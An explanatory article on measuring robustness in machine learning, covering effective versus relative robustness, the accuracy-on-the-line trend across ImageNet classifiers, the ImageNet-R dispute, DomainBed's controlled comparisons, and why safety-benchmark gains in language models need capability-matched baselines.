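# Robustness gains explained by general capability, and what this means for safety claims

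## Why a robustness gain has to be compared with a baseline

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when its inputs differ from the data it learned from. Researchers usually measure it by counting the model's right answers on a second, changed set of examples. A model that improves at its ordinary task tends to improve on the changed examples too, so a new training method can raise a robustness score just by producing a better model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) raised this problem for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. It found that most robustness methods of the time added little robustness on real photographs beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted.

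The same problem affects claims about AI safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether a better score on a safety benchmark (a standard test of some safety property) shows that a model is safer or only that it is more capable. Safetywashing is their word for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Its counterpart is differential progress, an improvement in a safety property beyond what rising capability alone would have brought.

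### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Suppose a conservation agency trains a classifier to recognise animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Its accuracy on new photographs from the same cameras is its in-distribution accuracy, because the test data come from the same source as the training data. If the agency then installs cameras in another forest, the angles, lighting and backgrounds change, but the task and the list of species stay the same. The classifier's accuracy on photographs from the new cameras is its out-of-distribution accuracy.

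The new forest is an example of natural distribution shift, because nobody has edited the photographs. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studied a shift of this kind, as well as shifts to satellite images from later years than the training images and to tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differ. A synthetic shift comes from modifying existing test pictures. Software can add fog, blur or noise, or compute a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier err (an adversarial example). Synthetic shifts are easier to define than natural ones and can be applied to any image, but natural shifts are the kind that occur when a classifier is in use.

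A drop in accuracy under natural shift could also come from bad labels or from pictures that nobody could identify. Taori and colleagues therefore chose test sets whose labels people had reviewed thoroughly. One of them replicates the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and people score about as well on it as on the original.

A robustness intervention is a training method, data change or model change meant to maintain performance under shift or attack. The conservation agency might add artificial noise to its training photographs, hoping the classifier will then handle grainy pictures from a night camera. Comparing accuracy on the new pictures before and after the change only partly answers whether the intervention worked.

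### Which of two models is more robust

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to illustrate the problem. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is the better choice for the shifted data, by one point. But its score drops 14 points under shift, while the first model's drops only 5, and Taori and colleagues call the first more robust despite its lower score under shift.

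Standard accuracy is a confounder here, a third variable that affects the score being studied and so obscures the effect of anything else. Subtracting accuracy under the shift from standard accuracy does not remove the confounder, because the amount of accuracy an ordinary model loses under the shift varies with its standard accuracy. A fair comparison needs an estimate of what an ordinary model with 80% or 90% standard accuracy would have scored under the same shift.

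To get that estimate, researchers run many ordinary models on both tests and plot one accuracy against the other. For many shifts the points fall close to a straight line once the axes have been rescaled, usually by the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, while logits have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can continue over the whole range. The rescaling also gives more weight to gains at high accuracy. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, whereas going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, adds 0.75. Miller and colleagues use the closely related probit scale, based on the normal distribution.

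Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the fitted curve as

β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b)

where x is in-distribution accuracy, expit is the inverse of the logit and turns the result back into an accuracy, and a linear regression supplies the slope w and the intercept b. This curve is the accuracy trend. Taori and colleagues fitted it only to standard models, meaning those with no robustness method and no training data beyond the usual ImageNet set. Had they included the robust models, the methods on trial would have helped to set their own bar.

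### Effective and relative robustness

With acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ for accuracy under shift, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the trend has ρ = 0, regardless of its accuracy. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) describes ρ as the excess over a baseline model with the same accuracy on the reference data. This is one case of a capability-matched baseline, which is the score expected of a model that has the same general capability but lacks the method under test.

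Relative robustness is simpler. If f′ is the model that results from applying an intervention to f, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

This is the same before-and-after comparison that the conservation agency made. An invented example shows how much ρ and τ can differ. If w = 1 and b = −0.6, the shift multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.55. The trend then predicts 63.5% accuracy under shift for a model with 76% standard accuracy, and 66.1% for a model with 78%. The three possible outcomes below are for an intervention on a model that starts exactly on the trend, at 76% and 63.5%.

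| Invented outcome | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Trend predicts | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better on both tests | 78% | 66.0% | 66.1% | +2.5 | −0.1 |
| Better only under shift | 76% | 66.0% | 63.5% | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Worse on both tests | 60% | 55.0% | 45.2% | −8.5 | +9.8 |

The first two methods reach the same accuracy under shift, so both could be reported as a gain of 2.5 points. In the first row, though, any ordinary improvement that brought the model to 78% would be expected to produce as large a gain. By definition, τ equals the change in ρ plus the movement along the trend. Here that movement is 2.6 points and the change in ρ is −0.1.

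The third row shows why a high ρ is not enough either. The model loses only 5 points to the shift and sits well above the trend, yet it gives fewer right answers on both tests than it did before the intervention. Taori and colleagues found a real example in adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples. Their test scored each classifier's worst answer among neighbouring video frames. The adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50, a standard network, had an average τ of −8.5 points, so they did worse on the shifted frames than the ordinary network. A useful intervention therefore needs a positive τ, which means that it helps on the shifted data, and a positive ρ, which means that the result exceeds what ordinary accuracy predicts.

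We can also use the invented curve to compare the earlier pair of models. It predicts 68.7% accuracy under the shift for the model with 80% standard accuracy and 83.2% for the one with 90%, so their ρ values are +6.3 and −7.2 points. The curve also shows why the raw drop is misleading. An ordinary model at 76% loses 12.5 points to this shift and an ordinary model at 90% loses 6.8, though neither has any effective robustness.

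Very small positive values mean little, since ordinary models scatter around the trend. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) counts an intervention as significant only if accuracy under shift is more than one standard deviation above what the trend predicts and τ is above zero. Its definition allows stricter thresholds.

This comparison only works if there is a trend to compare with. For one pair of image test sets, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting), training time and the amount of training data, and the models moved along the same line (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Better tuning or longer training can therefore produce a positive τ on its own, which is the practical reason for controlling for accuracy. With the hospital slides, however, models at 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged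 from about 50%, which is chance on that task, to 95% at the new hospital. A curve fitted to such scattered results predicts almost nothing, and a ρ computed from it would have little meaning. Shi and colleagues also show that the choice of in-distribution test can reverse a comparison between models with different training data.

### A baseline for language models

A language model has no single in-distribution accuracy, because it answers questions, writes code and solves mathematical problems, and no one test set represents all of its training data. Researchers usually substitute a composite of many test scores. They treat this composite as a measure of general capability, which is what a model's scores on many unrelated tasks have in common.

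The substitute is reasonable because those scores tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, and 1 means the orders are identical. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale and gives a model more credit for doing well on harder ones.

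Ren and colleagues instead built their composite from scores on twelve capability benchmarks. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then ran a principal component analysis. A model's capability score is its position on the first component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, which have not had the further training that makes a chat model. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. More recently, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores among frontier models, the most advanced of their time.

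That still leaves a fifth or more of the variance outside the composite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the method behind Epoch AI's index, acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe capability. It cites an analysis that found a second component. One end of this component combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models. Two models can therefore have the same composite score but differ in a skill that a safety test requires.

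Controlling for capability always means controlling for a particular measure of it, which is a bigger problem when the measure is narrow. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) averaged standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, to adjust the scores of AI agents. They point out that these tests don't measure tool use or planning, which agents need, so the adjusted results hold only relative to that composite.

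The analogy with image classifiers is also limited because the two image tests share a task and labels, which makes a close relation between their scores plausible. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests shares neither with a mathematics test, and its scores may rise with capability, fall with it or do neither. Researchers therefore have to measure the relation for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues do this with their capabilities correlation, the rank correlation between safety scores and capability scores across models.

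Models with similar task performance can differ in robustness, even when the two are strongly related. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models each question in 24 versions, varying the wording, the formatting and the model's settings in ways that should not change the answer. They counted how often a model gave the same answer to every version. Across models and datasets, task performance accounted for 92.4% of the variance in this consistency. But gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two sizes of the same open model, scored within one point of each other on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, while the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. This is a simple capability-matched comparison, though it matches the models on one task and not on general capability.

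### Across models and within a model

Comparing different models shows whether those with higher capability also get higher safety scores. Testing a method on a given model shows whether the method changes its score and whether its capability changes at the same time. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. Benchmark scores may follow capability closely across models while some method still raises one model's score without changing its capability. If a benchmark is unrelated to capability, there is still no guarantee that any method improves scores on it, and Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation does not by itself make a benchmark good.

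In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of a model's internal representations predicts how well training in one African language carries over to another. The rank correlation was −0.18 over all 396 combinations of model and language pair, but it was positive within each of the three models, between 0.37 and 0.60. The model with the highest average on the measure had the lowest average performance, and this difference between models outweighed the pattern within them.

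A pooled correlation can also shrink without reversing when differences between groups are removed. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between general knowledge scores and the success rate of attacks, which seemed to show that more capable models resist attacks better. Subtracting the average for each model and each language brought the correlation to −0.03. The correlation between general knowledge and the benchmark's measure of cultural sensitivity fell from 0.84 to 0.23. Most of the apparent link with capability therefore came from average differences between models and between languages.

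Testing a method on one model calls for comparing the model's safety and general capability scores before and after the method is applied. *SafeRI* (2026) does this for a method that intervenes selectively, token by token, in the output of models that take both images and text. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average safety score rose from 86.56 to 88.88, while the general score went from 67.85 to 67.64. Measured capability did not rise, so it cannot explain the safety gain. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reached almost the same safety score, 88.85, but its general score was only 44.95, a difference that safety scores alone would not show.

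On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, SafeRI raised both averages by 1.16 points. The before-and-after comparison cannot show whether this safety gain is larger than the one that usually accompanies a general gain of that size. For image classifiers, effective robustness provides that baseline by comparing a change within one model with a curve fitted across many models. This assumes that an ordinary improvement would have moved the model along the curve. Miller and colleagues tested that assumption for several image datasets, but it has to be tested separately for a safety benchmark.

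A loss of capability can also be mistaken for a loss of safety. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) averages eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks to check whether differences in misbehaviour might come from degraded models rather than the training methods under study. Scores on most of the eight stayed in a narrow band. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a case where lost ability did distort the results. They trained small language models further on harmless tasks and compared each with its own starting point. After training on questions with one-letter or one-word answers, some models replied to harmful requests with a single meaningless character. Llama Guard, an automatic judge of safety, marked many of these replies as unsafe, so models that had become less able to write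 a coherent answer were scored as less safe.

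## Comparisons across hundreds of image classifiers

To find out which robustness methods beat the accuracy trend, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Other researchers had already trained and published most of these classifiers. The testbed holds about a billion predictions, 100 times more than earlier studies of this kind.

### The models and the tests

The testbed has three main groups of models. The 78 standard models range from AlexNet, released in 2012, to the much more accurate EfficientNets. Another 86 use a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, a change to the architecture or data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. The last 30 were trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet set, in some cases a billion Instagram photographs. These groups total 194 models, although the testbed has 204. The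 full model list labels 88 models as standard, including some trained on only part of ImageNet.

Taori and colleagues fitted the trend to the standard models alone, then refitted it to 1,000 random resamples of those models to see how much it varied. When a shifted test covered fewer categories than ImageNet's 1,000, they calculated ordinary accuracy on only the matching categories.

Seven of the tests involve natural shift. Four of these use pictures from a different source. ImageNetV2 replicates the original test set, ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and the other two consist of single frames from the video collections ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two more tests use the same videos but score a classifier's worst answer among neighbouring frames. The seventh, ImageNet-A, contains only pictures that a particular network got wrong.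 The synthetic tests include 38 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, as well as adversarial attacks and pictures repainted in other styles.

### Most methods stayed on the trend

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the new photographs very well. Among standard models, the fit had an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames. The r² was lower on the YTBB-Robust frames, at 0.83, probably because their categories match ImageNet's poorly.

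Most robustness interventions fell close to the same line. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, is typical. The published ResNet-50 with CutMix had 78.6% ordinary accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the plain network, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −1.1 points, compared with −0.8. CutMix raised accuracy under shift by no more than expected from the gain in ordinary accuracy.

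Models trained on extra data did somewhat better, but not reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had the highest effective robustness of these models on ImageNetV2, at 2.1 points, and several models trained on Instagram photographs had about 1.5. The most accurate model in the testbed, an EfficientNet-L2 trained partly on 300 million Google images, had 1.1, because its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 that the trend predicted. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection scored −0.2, and all five BiT-M models, trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 categories, fell below the trend.

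The amount of data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, using between a half and a thirty-second of its images, or only 500, 250 or 125 of its categories. The smaller sets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, so more images of the same kind only moved a model along the trend. The larger collections may have helped because of their diversity or label quality, although these experiments could not rule out that extra data starts to help only beyond ImageNet's size.

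A few interventions passed both tests of usefulness on a single dataset. On the YTBB-Robust frames, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures scored 6.3 points higher than the ordinary network (its relative robustness) and 5.4 points above the trend (its effective robustness). For training on greyscale pictures, the figures were 1.8 and 6.9. Neither gain carried over to other datasets. On ImageNetV2, the JPEG-trained network was slightly below the trend, and because its ordinary accuracy had also fallen by 2.5 points, it would have given fewer right answers there than the ordinary network.

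### Corrupted pictures as a substitute for new ones

Researchers had often tested robustness on edited pictures because real shifted data are hard to collect. These tests are a good substitute only if models that withstand synthetic shift better than their accuracy predicts also do so on real photographs. Taori and colleagues checked this among the non-standard models. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. For example, the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which combines simple distortions at random, averaged 51% accuracy on corrupted pictures, against 42% for the plain network, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.5.

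Robustness to corruptions had a higher correlation, 0.61, with effective robustness on the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, perhaps because video frames often suffer from blur and compression. The correlation also varied by corruption, reaching 0.56 between one version of the brightness test and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightened pictures had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2. A corruption test can therefore help identify the more robust models in a collection even if training on that corruption doesn't improve robustness.

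### A test filtered to defeat one model

The plot for ImageNet-A bends sharply at ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues call this bend a "knee" and fitted a separate line on each side of it. ImageNet-A consists of labelled pictures from Flickr and other sites that a ResNet-50 misclassified. In the testbed, models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored near chance, which is 0.5% with 200 categories. Among models with higher ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50, each additional point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

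The filtering explains most of this shape. It removed every picture that ResNet-50 could classify, so that network was bound to score badly no matter how hard the pictures were for other networks. Weaker networks also scored badly because they shared many of its mistakes. Among more accurate networks, which shared fewer of those mistakes, accuracy rose quickly, while progress on the unfiltered tests remained slow. Robustness interventions made little difference on either side of the bend.

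A similar thing happened with Swag, a language test of common sense that its makers had filtered against existing models. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model, reached 86%. A large gain on a filtered test may therefore mainly reflect how a model differs from the one used as the filter. Measuring robustness by raw ImageNet-A scores would have made ordinary improvements in accuracy look like a dramatic advance in robustness.

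### The dispute over ImageNet-R

The strongest challenge to these results came from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They were responding to an early version of the testbed study, which covered only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and which they read as casting doubt on whether robustness interventions could help with natural shift at all. To test that, they built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, cartoons, toys and embroideries. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so the textures in ImageNet-R are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet. The shift counts as natural because the images are unedited.

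They also introduced DeepAugment, a data augmentation method. It passes each training picture through a second network, normally used to compress or sharpen images, while randomly disturbing that network's weights and internal signals. The output still shows the same object, with strange distortions. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
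|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| with pre-training on ten times more labelled pictures | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on renditions by 10.7 points but hardly changed the error on photographs, so better accuracy on photographs cannot explain the gain. Adversarial training had the smallest gap between the two error rates, but both were the highest of any method.

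Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their testbed and confirmed the effect. With DeepAugment and AugMix, a ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points, and a larger network, ResNeXt-101, had 11.2. One adversarially trained model with an added denoising step reached 22.7 points and had a positive relative robustness of 5.7. The loss in the table came from a different network and a different version of adversarial training. Models trained with extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. However, some of them were trained on Instagram photographs, which may have included many renditions, in which case ImageNet-R was hardly a shift for those models.

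Even the evidence on synthetic tests looked different for ImageNet-R. Among models with interventions other than adversarial training, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated at 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly found that every intervention that helped against artificial corruptions also helped on 1,000 Flickr photographs with real blur.

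Results on their other two datasets were closer to what the testbed would suggest. On shopfronts from Google Street View, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures from North America had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures from the same region and 56.7% on pictures from France. Four kinds of augmentation left the French error between 55.4% and 59.3%. On clothing pictures that varied in viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, no method did substantially better under shift than its score without the shift would explain. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tested helped consistently.

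The two groups therefore agree on more of the measurements than their summaries suggest. The claim that most interventions provide no robustness holds for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but not for natural shifts in general. The same ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix is 10.2 points above the trend on renditions and 0.1 points below it on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness is specific to a model and a shift, so whether most interventions fail depends on which shifts are counted. Plausibly, distorting textures during training helps when the test changes textures, but does little when the test shifts to French architecture.

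### The trend on other datasets

Miller and colleagues asked how far the trend extends beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations on them and on checkpoints saved during training. The models included older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, which often fell on the same line as neural networks. The table shows how well a straight line fitted the results on the probit scale.

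| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten categories | Replication of the test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects, to estimate their pose | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 |
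| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

The table omits the tissue slides described earlier because no line fitted their results. The scatter remained after averaging each model over ten training runs and after pre-training on ImageNet, but strong data augmentation reduced it. On the wildlife camera images, pre-trained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so whether a model has zero effective robustness depends on which group is used as the baseline.

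A simple mathematical model shows why a line might appear at all. Miller and colleagues considered two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, whose examples are scattered around the points μ and −μ with normally distributed noise of size σ. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a shift multiplies the signal μ by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and pushes the class centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Then

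Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ)·θ·Δ

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is nearly zero. This leaves a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to about 81.5%, regardless of how it was trained.

The derivation also shows how a model can fall off the line. Pre-training data may contain information about Δ, so that θ is no longer independent of the shift. An adversary can choose Δ to suit the classifier under attack, or the noise may change in shape as well as size. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of noise shape on CIFAR-10. When they replaced plain Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This matched the derivation's specific prediction, even though real photographs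 are far more complicated than the two clouds of points it assumes.

Later work identified other conditions under which the linear relationship fails. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrongly labelled training examples combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work only in the training data, can bend the line into a crescent.

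### Newer classifiers

The original testbed contained few of the model types now in use, and several studies from 2025 help update it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models, including transformers and models trained on both images and text. For each question, it used only networks available in every version under comparison, which is fairer than comparing all robust models with all standard ones. Adversarial training improved its measure of out-of-distribution robustness and reduced ordinary accuracy, much as in the older testbed. Models trained on images and text were fairly robust to changes of domain.

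Their measure is the share of ordinary accuracy that a model keeps under distribution shift, not effective robustness. Like the raw drop, this share can improve simply because ordinary accuracy does.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) did control for accuracy. It tested classifiers on distortions of gradually increasing strength and found that larger models lost less accuracy. To check whether size itself was responsible, it used a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities after removing what each shares with a third. With ordinary accuracy removed, the correlation between size and accuracy under shift was −0.358 within DeiT3, a family of transformers. The larger DeiT3 models did better because they were more accurate in general, and at equal accuracy extra size went with slightly worse results. This result comes from a single family, so it may not hold for others.

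For self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled pictures before being fitted to a task, the strength of the trend depends heavily on the test. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, but only about 0.6 for renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, which leaves almost two thirds of the variance unexplained. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a weaker guide to performance on these last three tests, which gave rise to the dispute, and a baseline calculated from it is less certain.

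Interventions are also less reliable when training data are scarce. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* found that methods that had helped with a full training set often failed on wildlife pictures or tissue slides when only a few thousand examples were available.

### What ready-made models cannot settle

A method that stays on the trend may still be worth using. A more accurate classifier usually gives more right answers on shifted data too, which matters to someone choosing a model for a new forest or hospital. The method may also have benefits that the natural tests do not measure. Four ResNet-50s in the testbed come from a project on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise. The one trained without noise had 75.7% ordinary accuracy and averaged 21% under four adversarial attacks. The one trained with the lowest of three noise levels had 70.3%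 ordinary accuracy and averaged 64% under the same attacks. Both had an effective robustness of 0.3 points on ImageNetV2, so the defence appears to make no difference there. Taori and colleagues warn against using their results to argue for stopping research on adversarial examples, which they regard as a security problem.

Conversely, Miller and colleagues point out that a classifier can rise above the CIFAR-10 line just by answering at random some of the time, although this lowers its accuracy on both tests.

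The seven natural shifts were also a small sample, which Taori and colleagues chose because other researchers already used them widely. They acknowledge that they did not test for differences between demographic groups. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, raise a more serious objection. They argue that benchmarks showing a strong trend often lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations they are supposed to test. If so, a method designed to remove shortcuts has little chance of showing a benefit on those benchmarks. Even where such changes exist, pooling all the pictures in a test set can hide them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for groups of related pictures and found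 some on which more accurate models did worse.

The hardest problem for causal claims is that the models came from different projects, which used different code, training schedules and tuning. Among the most accurate models, the EfficientNet-L2 with the best result on ImageNetV2 differed from ordinary networks in size, training method and data, so the testbed results cannot show which of these helped. Three plain ResNet-50s, with ordinary accuracies between 75.7% and 76.1% and no robustness method, still had effective robustness of −0.8, −0.4 and +0.3 points on ImageNetV2, a 1.1-point range as large as the EfficientNet-L2's whole advantage. To establish an effect of that size, the same people need to train the same network twice and change only the method.

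## Controlled comparisons that hold the model and tuning fixed

In a controlled rerun, researchers train every method themselves, using the same network, training data, tuning budget and rule for picking the final model. They also train the ordinary model, so they can measure its score under shift instead of estimating it from a trend.

Tuning has to be equal because trying more hyperparameter settings tends to raise the best score. Hyperparameters are values, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. Suppose accuracy under shift varies between random settings with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new method has no effect. Its developers try 20 settings and keep the best. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.9 points above the mean. A baseline that gets one random setting will on average score at the mean, so the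 new method appears to add about 1.9 points. Giving the baseline 20 tries as well removes this difference on average.

A rerun still measures relative robustness, so a method that raised accuracy on every test would score higher even if it stayed on the accuracy trend. But a rerun can rule out a better network, more data or more tuning as the cause of the gain.

### Domain generalisation under one protocol

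DomainBed is an influential rerun of this kind. It covers domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from several sources, or domains, and is tested on a new one. For example, it might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and be tested on sketches. Specialised algorithms use the differences between training domains to look for features that will also work in a new one. The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises average error on the pooled data.

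*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* has two versions. The first release (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ERM, and involved 45,900 networks. The later conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen, including ERM, and involved 58,000 networks. The figures below come from the conference version unless stated otherwise.

Both versions used seven datasets. Five contain images such as wildlife camera shots, product photographs and clip art. For these five, every algorithm started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet. The other two contain handwritten digits, rotated in one and coloured in the other, and the algorithms used smaller networks for them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study twice with new settings, starting weights and data splits.

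ERM had an average accuracy of 66.6% on the unseen domains. Four of the thirteen competitors scored higher, and the other nine scored lower. CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of a network's internal features similar across training domains, scored highest at 67.5%. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant, although three repetitions could easily miss a small real advantage. The average includes two datasets of digits, on which CORAL and ERM tied. On the other five datasets, CORAL led by about 1.3 points.

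The results are close partly because many of the algorithms are ERM plus a penalty. If tuning sets the penalty's weight near zero, the algorithm behaves like ERM.

Changing the network had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, or about 5 points on the five datasets that use a ResNet. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, so anyone comparing new results with their published figures could credit an algorithm with a gain that came from the network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that a pre-trained model's ImageNet accuracy is the main influence on its performance in new domains. The ImageNet testbed showed the same pattern across published models.

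Their ERM also did well against published results, averaging 81.9% on four datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. But on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM reached 85.5%, while a published algorithm had reached 87.8%. They point out that stronger implementations of the competing algorithms might still beat ERM.

### How the final model is chosen

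Each algorithm produced 20 candidate models per test domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing among them. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on withheld examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation withholds each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the withheld domains. The oracle rule picks the model that does best on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle rule a valid way to compare algorithms, because in practice nobody has examples from the test domain.

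| Selection rule | ERM, average | CORAL, average | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Oracle | 68.7% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

The choice of model-selection rule changed ERM's average by up to 5.5 points, while the best algorithm's lead over ERM was at most 1.8. If a researcher selected CORAL models with the oracle rule and ERM models with training-domain validation, CORAL would appear to gain 2.6 points over ERM, but 2.1 of those points would come from the selection rule.

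The results on coloured digits show how much a method's performance can depend on the selection rule. The digits' colour is a misleading clue to the label, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was designed for such cases. It looks for features on which the same simple classifier works best in every training domain. IRM led ERM by 9.9 points under the oracle rule, but by only 0.5 with training-domain validation. IRM could evidently produce a better model, but there was no reliable way to recognise it from the training data. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

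The table also contradicts one of the study's main claims, that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. CORAL beat it by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. The claim fits the 2020 version, where the largest lead was 0.9 points.

Equal tuning may not remove every advantage. Yu (2024) warns in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test domain can leak in even under DomainBed's rules, because researchers may have used earlier test results to choose the range of settings to search. DomainBed also lets an algorithm use different settings for each test domain, whereas a deployed model has to handle many new domains with the same settings.

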